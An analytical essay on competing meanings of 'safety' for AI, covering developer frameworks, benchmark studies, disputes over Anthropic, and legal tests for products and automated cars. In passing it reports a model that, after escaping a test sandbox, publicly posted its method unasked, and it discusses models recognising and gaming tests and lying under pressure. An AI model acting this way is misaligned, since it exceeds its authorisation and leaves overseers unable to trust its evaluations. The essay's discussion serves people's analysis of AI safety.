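The companies are most specific about which harms they want to prevent and least specific about how much risk is acceptable. They mostly judge their own safety, although Anthropic writes that outside bodies should eventually decide whether developers' arguments are good enough. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relies on these documents alone to satisfy the law, since both have separate frameworks for legal compliance.

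### One model, opposite verdicts

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the tests they ran and the results. In April 2026 Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected organizations. The model was the best-aligned Anthropic had released on nearly every measure it had, and was much less willing than its predecessor to cooperate with misuse. Yet Anthropic thought it probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any of its earlier models. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and people trust it with more important work.

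A journalist could accurately have called the model either Anthropic's safest or its most dangerous. In one test, a researcher told an early version to try to break out of a secured computing environment and send a message. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic also considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release.

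### Why developers define safety this way

The developers' best reason for this view is that the worst harms have no accident record. An aviation authority can count crashes, but no terrorist has yet caused a pandemic with the help of AI. Anthropic (2026), announcing the new version of its policy, describes the problem as managing risks that don't exist when the policy is written but could emerge quickly. Developers therefore measure what a model can do, which they can test before anyone gets hurt. Nuclear engineers also had very few meltdowns to count, but they could estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves, whereas a neural network has no comparable list of parts.

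Models' abilities have also turned out to be hard to measure. Anthropic admits that its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic says it added the safeguards anyway as a precaution. That was sensible, but because Anthropic was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

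Developers also point out that general-purpose models have no fixed use. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat programs. By early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. A hazard analysis of the 2023 product would have missed most of what customers later did with it, but a threshold for biological skill applies however the model is used. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that theory alone can't predict every problem with alignment, so developers must also learn from real-world use.

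Learning from use works well for small, reversible harms, such as a rude answer. It would be reckless for irreversible harms, which is why OpenAI requires safeguards against them before release. Wrong medical advice falls between the two. It can kill a patient, yet it is far below any capability threshold, and a developer that relies on experience may learn of the problem only after someone has been hurt. The engineers' case for assessing each use separately is strongest here, and the developers' reasons do little to counter it.

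Finally, developers have to deal with deliberate misuse. An attacker can keep trying prompts until one works, then share it with thousands of others. OpenAI lists several possible defenses: a model that resists attempts to get around its refusals, monitoring that catches malicious users in time, and limits on who gets access. These resemble a security department's work more than an aircraft designer's, which helps explain why AI companies borrowed the term "red-teaming". Developers still have to look for harms that well-meaning users might suffer.

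### Whether safety tests measure safety

Even if a company says what it means by "safety", its tests may measure something else. Richard Ren and colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used principal component analysis to combine dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a weighted total that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. They treated this total as a measure of general capability and correlated it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. A correlation near 1 would mean that more capable models almost always got better safety scores, while one near 0 would mean that capability made no consistent difference.

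Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. Some measures of bias and of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, were much less closely correlated with capability. More capable models did worse on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, because they knew more. Ren and colleagues warned of "safetywashing", in which companies present ordinary progress in capability as progress on safety. They recommended that safety researchers concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

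An improvement in a safety score can be real even when the score correlates highly with general capability. A model that knows more medicine will probably recommend fewer wrong doses, and patients benefit whether or not anyone calls that safety research. But the study is a reason not to give a developer special credit for safety scores that rose only because its model got smarter. It covers models from 2024 or earlier, most of which did little besides answer questions.

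*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by some of the same researchers, follows that recommendation by measuring honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers first established what a model believed, then pressured it to say something else. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

A newer difficulty is that models may recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, and its August report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A model could then score well on accepting oversight because it recognized the test. In that case, greater capability might raise the safety score while making it less informative.

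### Calling a company safe or unsafe

People also use the word about companies. In early 2026 Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, reported that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its US tax filings. The company had earlier described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", but in the filing for 2024 the mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI can answer that it had already used the second wording in its 2018 charter. Its Preparedness Framework also states the mission without "safely", but the next sentence commits the company to developing and deploying AI safely.

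Deleting the word from OpenAI's mission statement is weak evidence that the company changed its practices. A mission statement doesn't specify harms or levels of risk, so the deletion didn't loosen any limit on a model. It may still matter as a sign of priorities, especially if someone later tries to hold OpenAI's nonprofit parent to its stated purpose.

Anthropic faced a more direct accusation on November 18, 2026, just before its shares began trading. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced an open letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, even though the company warns that such AI could escape human control. They also say that Anthropic uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories include the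 psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about pledges is partly right. Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause unilaterally, but it published a long explanation and a record of the changes.

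Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defended the company's approach at the end of the month in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that Anthropic tries to start a "Race to the Top" by showing that responsible practices are possible, so that competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, but he concedes that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also admits to many mistakes. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI. These proposals don't settle the lobbying charge, since a company can support one bill and weaken another.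 *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, is not satisfied by the claim that Anthropic races more carefully than others. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he says he doesn't know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors, but argues that anyone who builds it must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

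Amodei and the signatories are partly arguing about different claims. Amodei claims that the world faces less risk from AI with Anthropic in it than without it. The signatories object to what Anthropic is trying to build and how it seeks power. Anthropic could be more careful than its rivals and still impose a risk that the public would reject. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he doesn't say how small, and the signatories don't say what level they would accept. Guide 51's advice to replace "safe" with something more specific would help both sides. For example, "not a safe AI company" is more striking than "Anthropic no longer promises to pause if its competitors don't", but readers can check the second claim against the policy.

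## The case for a wider meaning or for several meanings

Replacing "safe" with a more specific word works for a floor-covering, but a research field or a government institute still needs a name. People disagree about what "AI safety" should cover. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini want it to cover all work against harm from AI. Others would let each group keep its own meaning, as long as the shared term helps them work together. Both views allow the term to include harms such as biased lending, which Guide 51 doesn't name and which fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

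### One field for every harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose what they call the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. A study of why a hiring program rejects more women would belong, and so would a study of whether a future AI might resist being shut down.

According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, many researchers would accept this definition if asked but use narrower ones in practice. One, the Catastrophic Conception, limits the field to catastrophic harm from future systems. The other, the Engineering Conception, treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and admits only research that uses that discipline's methods.

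Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between the three using conceptual engineering, which judges a definition by how well it serves our purposes. They want a definition of AI safety to explain why the standard examples of AI safety research belong together, and to help reduce the harm that AI causes.

The Safety Conception serves the first purpose fairly well. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods work on both mild and severe harms. A language model can write hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. The Catastrophic Conception would put these two problems in different fields. The Engineering Conception would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reason to seek power, as well as proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them.

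For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects by how much they would reduce harm of any kind, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. They expect the first to prevent the most harm, because the other two rule out some useful projects in advance. They add that the first community will still fund research on catastrophes if that is the best way to reduce harm, though they suspect it isn't.

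The way this comparison is set up makes it almost certain to be true. A community that always picks the most useful projects will do better than one that can't pick some of them, but no real community knows which projects are most useful, and it can't find out from a definition. A broad field might drift toward whatever is easiest to measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that research on existing systems is easier to do and to assess.

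Their case against the Engineering Conception also has a weak point. They write that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous AI, but researchers have since begun to apply hazard analysis to loss of control. They also don't answer Khlaaf's complaint about missing hazard analyses, which is about the evidence for a product's safety, not about what counts as part of a field. The Safety Conception doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so someone could accept it completely and still not know whether a given chatbot is safe.

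Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction from AI for more than a decade, thinks it is a mistake to use a single name for all these problems. Albergotti (2024) reports in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that Yudkowsky wants one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for getting banks' AI to make fair loans, because different problems call for different thinking. His objection still needs an answer even if hate speech and bomb-making instructions have a common cause, since two harms with the same cause may need very different limits. Extinction is irreversible, for example, while a bank can find and reverse an unfair decision. Yudkowsky also guesses that people who work on bias are broadening the term to stop efforts to prevent extinction, but he offers no evidence for that.

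Albergotti also warns that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm, would struggle if it also had to fight discrimination and retrain people who had lost their jobs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. But the two kinds of work could share a name without sharing a team, as surgery and epidemiology do in medicine.

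### What AI safety papers are about

Part of this dispute is about what researchers publish, which can be checked. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) checked it in a systematic review, *AI Safety for Everyone*. On November 1, 2023, they searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential ones. They kept 383 after removing papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give the need for safe AI as a motivation, or applied only to one narrow use.

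They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. Some papers fitted more than one type, so the percentages below are shares of 475 assignments, not of the 383 papers.

| Type of risk | Typical problem | Assignments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A model fails on corrupted or unusual data | 110 | 23.2% |
| Lack of monitoring | People can't tell how a model reaches its decisions | 72 | 15.2% |
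| System misspecification | Designers misunderstand what the system has to do | 66 | 13.9% |
| Lack of control enforcement | A system's goals conflict with what people want | 57 | 12.0% |
| Unsafe exploration | A system tries dangerous actions while learning | 54 | 11.4% |
| Adversarial attack | An attacker alters data to fool a model | 49 | 10.3% |
| Non-stationary distribution | Conditions change after training | 47 | 9.9% |
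| Undesirable behavior | A system tampers with its own reward or resists correction | 20 | 4.2% |

The few papers that directly discuss existential risk are in the last and smallest group. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) adds that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk. She concludes that AI safety is the latest branch of an old engineering tradition and that extinction should not dominate it.

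The review refutes the idea that AI safety research is all about extinction, but its method probably exaggerated how much of the research concerns other things. Searching for "robust" brought in a lot of work on noisy data, and the search left out online forums and most preprints, where researchers who worry about catastrophe often publish. The review also supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini less than it might seem to, because its largest group concerns reliability, which Leveson distinguishes from safety, and none of its eight types is discrimination.

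*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a larger follow-up by the same two researchers, compared 1,780 AI safety papers with 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences. One of the researchers classified every paper by its title and abstract. Ethics researchers often involved affected people in the design of a system, which safety researchers hardly ever did. Only safety researchers monitored models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. Both groups worried about misleading benchmarks and weak governance. Both also wanted models to be explainable, ethics researchers so that people could hold someone accountable after a failure, and safety researchers to prevent the failure.

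The follow-up also found that the two sets of papers were growing more similar, mostly because safety papers were becoming more like ethics papers. That could mean the fields are converging, but the researchers warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike.

### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli explain the wider meaning as an example of concept creep, the psychologist Nick Haslam's 2016 term for the gradual expansion in the meaning of words about harm. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. People later applied it to milder acts, such as one-off or unintended unkindness (vertical creep), and to new kinds of behavior, such as shunning a colleague at work (horizontal creep).

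Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety", which for engineers concerned health, property and the environment, took on a wider meaning once people applied it to AI. It spread horizontally to other kinds of harm, including existential risk and systemic injustice, such as hiring software that disadvantages one race. It also spread vertically to milder harms, from injury and trauma down to anxiety or low mood after long conversations with a chatbot. They attribute much of this widening to the technology itself, because a chatbot can adapt to one person's weaknesses and do the same with millions of others. An effect that is mild for most users may be serious for a vulnerable one.

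Fearnley and Habli defend counting extinction as a new kind of harm, which seems odd because engineers have always counted deaths. They argue that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and concerns speculative future systems.

Whether a use of "safety" counts as creep also depends on what the term originally meant. Albergotti reports that for most of the decade before 2024, a small group used "AI safety" to mean catastrophic risk, while people who studied bias considered themselves a separate field. By that account, bias was added to the meaning later. But Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Albergotti that the term had been broad from the beginning and that the UK had tried to narrow it. Some apparent creep may therefore be different communities using the same word, with none of them stretching it very far.

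Fearnley and Habli list two benefits of the wider meaning. It leads developers to look for more kinds of harm and for how those harms interact. It also requires developers who write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, to be clearer about which harms the case covers. The second benefit is doubtful, because a wider meaning makes it more important to name the harms but doesn't force anyone to name them.

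The drawbacks they describe are quarrels within the field, an overloaded discipline and a vaguer concept. They quote John Tasioulas, who directs an institute for AI ethics at Oxford. After the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, he complained that its declaration had stretched safety beyond catastrophe and threats to life and limb, to human rights, the UN's development goals and "pretty much all values under the sun". If he is right, asking whether a system is safe becomes much the same as asking whether it is good, which no inspector can test.

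This objection applies only partly to the Safety Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions about who may legitimately hold power, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and efforts to make AI improve people's lives. But "harm" can also be read broadly. An unfair loan decision, for example, is an injustice that also costs the applicant money.

Fearnley and Habli take no side on whether the expansion is progress. They warn against treating everything as a safety issue, but also against a definition so narrow that it excludes real damage. They ask researchers and policymakers to say which meaning they are using.

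### Several meanings at once

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, describes AI safety as a "boundary object" rather than trying to settle on one definition. Different communities can share a boundary object and work on it together although they understand it differently. Wang's example of such cooperation is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which put civil rights, disruption to jobs and biosecurity under the same heading.

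Wang also shows how much the meanings can differ. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* treated discrimination as a safety problem, whereas California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and enormous financial damage. A hiring model that rejected qualified women but could not help cause harm on that scale could satisfy the bill but not the *Blueprint*.

Wang sees the disagreement as partly about who is supposed to be safe. People who fear extinction usually mean humanity as a whole, but a broad average can hide harm to one person. At the 2023 summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatened her with an explicit deepfake.

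A loose shared term is useful when people are forming a coalition or drawing up an agenda, but it causes trouble when someone has to apply it. Wang himself thinks that US limits on chip exports are mostly about competition with China, yet people can defend them as AI safety, which hides the possibility that the rivalry makes a catastrophe more likely. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and found that people used the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem, which they believe hinders a coordinated response.

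*Bridging the Gap* also warns that groups can attend the same conferences but talk past each other, and overlook problems that belong to both. Suppose a chatbot's filter catches requests for weapons in English but misses them in Yoruba. Fairness researchers might leave this to the people who work on misuse, who might never test the filter in Yoruba.

### Two institutes change their names

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the boundaries of a field to affect its priorities and which experts governments listen to. If so, a new name might change an institution's work. Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. It is hard to tell whether the new names themselves had any effect, because officials announced new tasks when they changed the names.

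The British institute began with a broad remit, which ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the possibility of humanity losing control of AI completely, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023). In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also quoted Kyle as saying the institute's work "won't change".

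Ten days later, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the staff "have always focussed on", and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the institute's 2023 remit. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported criticism from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, and others. But the remit doesn't show what work the institute actually did, and it may never have done much on bias.

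Research on loss of control continued at the AI Security Institute after the change. The institute still lists alignment among its research areas, along with whether models can copy themselves or evade control. In February 2026 it announced 60 alignment projects under a £27 million program, and in April it published work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree with their users. Lin and colleagues define security as protection against deliberate attack, and much of this research falls outside that definition.

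The British government also kept the wider meaning. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, reports that the government has interpreted the term as preventing and mitigating both accidental and deliberate harms from AI.

The American change went further, at least on paper. In early 2024, according to Albergotti, the mandate of the US AI Safety Institute included nuclear weapons, privacy and workforce skills. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) assigned the center to test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems. The center would also assess international competition in AI and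 resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, but its listed tasks did not include privacy or workforce skills.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw a turn from reducing long-term risk toward speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. The announced tasks partly support both views. The center would keep testing models for dangerous abilities, but it would also promote the industry whose products it tests, a role its old name did not suggest.

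## The regulators' view: safe means meeting the test in the law

Statutes and regulations determine what companies may sell, and renaming an institute does not change them. Regulators need a definition of "safe" that will hold up in court if a manufacturer sues, so they consider a product safe if it meets the legal test for that kind of product. Public law has no single test for all products, so a heart pump, a kitchen knife and a car can all be legally safe for different reasons.

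### Different tests for different products

US vehicle law defines "motor vehicle safety" in section 30102(a)(9) of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. The term means that a vehicle performs in a way that protects the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents resulting from its design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury when an accident happens. A car with excellent brakes would fail the test if its fuel tank burst in minor collisions. The definition also covers a vehicle that nobody is driving, such as one that catches fire in a garage.

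The statute doesn't define how much risk is unreasonable. Manufacturers can sell a new model without a government license, but if it turns out to have a safety defect, they must notify the owners and fix it. Regulators therefore often have to decide whether a particular fault in cars already on the road creates an unreasonable risk.

Under the rule for medical devices, 21 CFR 860.7(d)(1) (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012), there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits to health outweigh any probable risks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this weighing an essential part of its decision. An implanted heart pump that causes strokes in some patients can be safe under this rule if most patients who receive it would otherwise die.

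Counting benefits when deciding whether a product is "safe" is less strange in medicine than elsewhere, because the patient who bears the risk usually also gets the benefit and can refuse the treatment. Under the rule, isolated case reports cannot show that a device is safe, but officials may use them to identify a device whose safety is questionable.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, covers most consumer products that have no safety rules of their own. Article 3(2) defines a "safe product" as one that, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, presents no risk or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use". Those risks must also be acceptable and consistent with a high level of consumer protection. A kitchen knife can be safe even though it cuts people, because it has to be sharp to be useful. A knife whose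 handle snaps is dangerous, because a knife can do its job without that risk.

Under Article 6, officials applying this test must consider children, older people and people with disabilities, as well as products that look like food, such as cupcake-shaped soap. They must also consider protection against hackers where an attack could make the product dangerous, so EU law treats part of security as safety. But under Article 6(2), a product is not dangerous merely because a safer one exists or the maker could have made it safer.

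The EU's AI Act uses the word "safety" to decide which AI systems need extra regulation. An AI system that serves as a "safety component" of certain products, such as elevators, can count as high-risk, which gives its provider additional duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition of "safety component" in Article 3(14). A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only saves electricity in an elevator would still qualify if a malfunction could injure passengers.

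A safety component can itself be safe, because the label depends only on what it does or what could happen if it fails. The amendment also postponed the duties for AI in these products to August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The Act lists fundamental rights separately from health and safety, which fits Yudkowsky's wish for separate names. A biased hiring program can therefore be high-risk in EU law without being unsafe.

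### Britain's test and its numbers

In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks to workers and others "so far as is reasonably practicable". The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats this as equivalent to making a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* relies on a 1949 court decision, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, for the meaning of these phrases. Under that decision, an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. It would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five people from bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150.

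Inspectors usually compare an employer's precautions with recognized good practice, which requires no calculation. Calculation becomes more useful when a technology is new or the possible accident is very serious. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical hazards and has since been withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It also mentioned a suggestion that costs might have to reach as much as ten times the benefits before an employer could refuse to pay.

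Suppose 50 workers at a plant each face a one-in-10,000 chance of death a year, and a new valve would halve that risk for 20 years. On average the valve would prevent 0.05 deaths, a benefit worth £82,500. If it cost £200,000, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under ALARP the company might still have to install it, because a cost 2.4 times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate.

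HSE also publishes numerical limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. It considers a risk of death above one in 1,000 a year unacceptable for almost any group of workers. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them, the limit is one in 10,000 a year, the same as the upper limit Starr proposed for nuclear power. HSE considers a risk below one in a million a year broadly acceptable. Between these levels, people may have to tolerate the risk, but only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. HSE has a separate limit for disasters. The chance of an accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more people should not exceed one in 5,000 a year.

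These numbers decide fewer cases than one might expect. HSE calls them guidelines and says that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, even the combined category of farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) had a death rate of only about one in 13,000 workers. A risk below the lowest number can also still lead to enforcement. In the late 1990s gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Britain, but HSE acted against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because their tenants bore much more of the risk than the average suggested. (Aviation authorities rely more heavily on numbers, but for the failure rates of aircraft systems.)

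### The benzene case

A US case shows what can happen when an agency treats any risk as unsafe. Benzene, an ingredient of gasoline, causes leukemia at high exposures. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut its limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, so it set the limit as low as it thought industry could manage. When it proposed the rule, it asked for comments on whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether 10 parts per million was dangerous.

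The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against OSHA in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", and that a workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm. OSHA had to find such a risk, and show that it could reduce that risk, before issuing a new standard.

Only three other justices joined Stevens's reasoning about "safe", so quoting it as the view of the whole Court overstates its support. William Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally handed the agency a decision that belonged to lawmakers. Four justices dissented. The decision is good evidence that US judges can read "safe" as allowing some risk, but not that they all agree on how much.

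Stevens and two of the others also said OSHA had to prove that long-term exposure at the old limit was more likely than not to present a significant risk, although it didn't need scientific certainty or have to wait for deaths. In Britain, the employer has to prove that a further precaution would be grossly disproportionate. If nobody knows how dangerous a chemical is, who has the burden of proof can matter more than the definition of "safe", because that side will probably lose.

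### Why the law has several meanings

The table compares the tests that regulators apply to products and workplaces.

| Law | What it covers | How benefits count | What can follow from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title 49 of the U.S. Code | Motor vehicles | The definition doesn't mention them, but "unreasonable" leaves room for them | A recall |
| Device rule in the Code of Federal Regulations | Medical devices | Directly, against the risks | The FDA can refuse approval |
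| General Product Safety Regulation, from the European Union | Consumer products without more specific rules | Only through risks that the product's use makes unavoidable | Withdrawal from sale or a recall |
| Health and Safety at Work Act, as HSE applies it | Workplaces | Through the cost of further precautions | The employer must add precautions |
| US workplace safety law, as Stevens read it | Exposure to toxic substances at work | Only after the agency has found a significant risk | The agency can set a stricter limit |

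The best argument for having several meanings of "safety" is that each test suits its own product and would work badly for others. If regulators judged toasters as they judge heart pumps, a company could defend a toaster that electrocuted a few customers a year by citing its benefits to everyone else. Under the toaster test, regulators might reject a heart pump that could save thousands of lives because a few patients would have a stroke.

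A regulator can also have good reason to set different limits for the same harm, depending on how much it would cost to reduce the risk. HSE generally advises against new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed ten in a million a year, a tenth of its general limit for the public. It can be stricter here because refusing permission for new houses costs much less than making an existing plant safer.

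This argument justifies different tests, but not vague ones. Safety engineers complain that AI companies don't say how much risk is acceptable, and most of these laws don't give a number either. But they do let a regulator or court overrule the manufacturer, which usually makes the first assessment of its own product. Legislators did not write these tests for general-purpose AI models, and most of the newer laws on frontier AI work differently.

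### How safe an automated car has to be

Automated cars are difficult to regulate because the regulator has to judge the car's driving as well as the machine itself. Under section 1 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a self-driving vehicle must be able to travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. Whether a vehicle meets this test can depend on where and when it drives. As of June 2026, section 1 was not yet in force.

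Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires Britain's transport secretary to write safety principles with two aims. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and Britain's roads should be safer with them than without them. The aims differ because the average safety of human drivers reflects everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A car slightly safer than that average could make the roads safer and still drive less safely than a careful and competent person.

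The government published a draft of the principles in June 2026, in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers and no higher. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this was too low for machines that never get tired. Manufacturers answered that nobody had defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it. The government also worries that a stricter rule would delay the cars and their benefits.

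The draft gives no target such as "30 percent fewer collisions". According to *Automated vehicles*, early fleets will be too small to show reliably whether they have met such a target, and crash data arrive too late to help decide whether to allow a car on the road. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles. They would have about a 60 percent chance of driving 50 million miles without killing anyone, so an automated fleet that did the same would have proved very little about its death rate.

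The draft instead lists ten principles, mostly about behavior that examiners can test, such as anticipating hazards and responding to emergency services. Similarly, for automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner. But a car might pass such tests and still drive badly in a situation the examiners didn't think of. The Act partly addresses this by requiring the government to monitor the cars' performance and report on it every year.

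International rules combine the American phrase "unreasonable risk" with the British comparison to a careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted a regulation for driverless systems on June 24, 2026. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, which the draft text explained as being at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

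Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, also uses "absence of unreasonable risk" as its standard for deciding whether its software is ready. The standard doesn't include a number, so Waymo has to argue that its evidence is good enough. Its crash record is a large part of that evidence. *Automated vehicles* reports that Waymo's own peer-reviewed research covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The research found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A study of insurance claims using data from Waymo also found large reductions.

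These results are impressive, and a reduction of that size is hard to explain by drunk drivers alone. But they come from one company on American roads, and the British government warns that other companies' cars may do worse.

Koopman argues that fewer crashes on average are not enough. An average can hide risk that has moved from one group to another, for example from passengers to pedestrians. It can also hide driving that would be negligent in a human. Twenty years without an accident don't excuse a person who runs a red light and hits a cyclist, and Koopman sees no reason to treat a computer driver differently.

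The main argument against Koopman's position is that people also die when deployment is delayed. If a fleet prevents many injuries, more people will get hurt if it stays off the road while engineers work on its remaining faults. This is a strong reason not to demand perfection before allowing any automated cars, but a much weaker reason to leave a known fault in place, because the company can often fix the fault and keep the benefits.

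### A hypothetical car that hits fire engines

Suppose that a company's automated cars have 80 injury crashes over a distance in which average drivers would have 100 and careful and competent drivers would have 60. Six of the 80 are collisions with fire engines or ambulances parked with their lights flashing, whereas average drivers would have only one such collision. These numbers are invented, and the verdicts below are only a likely reading of each test.

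Under US vehicle law, the cars probably have a safety defect. Six similar collisions suggest a fault in how the software detects parked vehicles, and section 30102 covers accidents that result from a vehicle's performance. The company could argue that its overall record makes the risk reasonable. But the definition contains no explicit exception for defective cars that avoid crashes elsewhere, and a regulator would have good grounds to seek a recall. The recall might involve a software update, after which the cars could keep preventing other crashes.

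Under the British Act, the cars would serve the aim of making the roads safer if they replaced average drivers, but they would fall short of careful and competent drivers, who would have 20 fewer injury crashes. Even if the cars matched those drivers' total, they would have trouble meeting the draft principles, under which they should respond safely to emergency services and not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. Firefighters and paramedics would face six times as many of these collisions as before. The transport secretary could refuse to authorize the cars. Limiting them to certain streets would not help much, because a fire engine can park almost anywhere.

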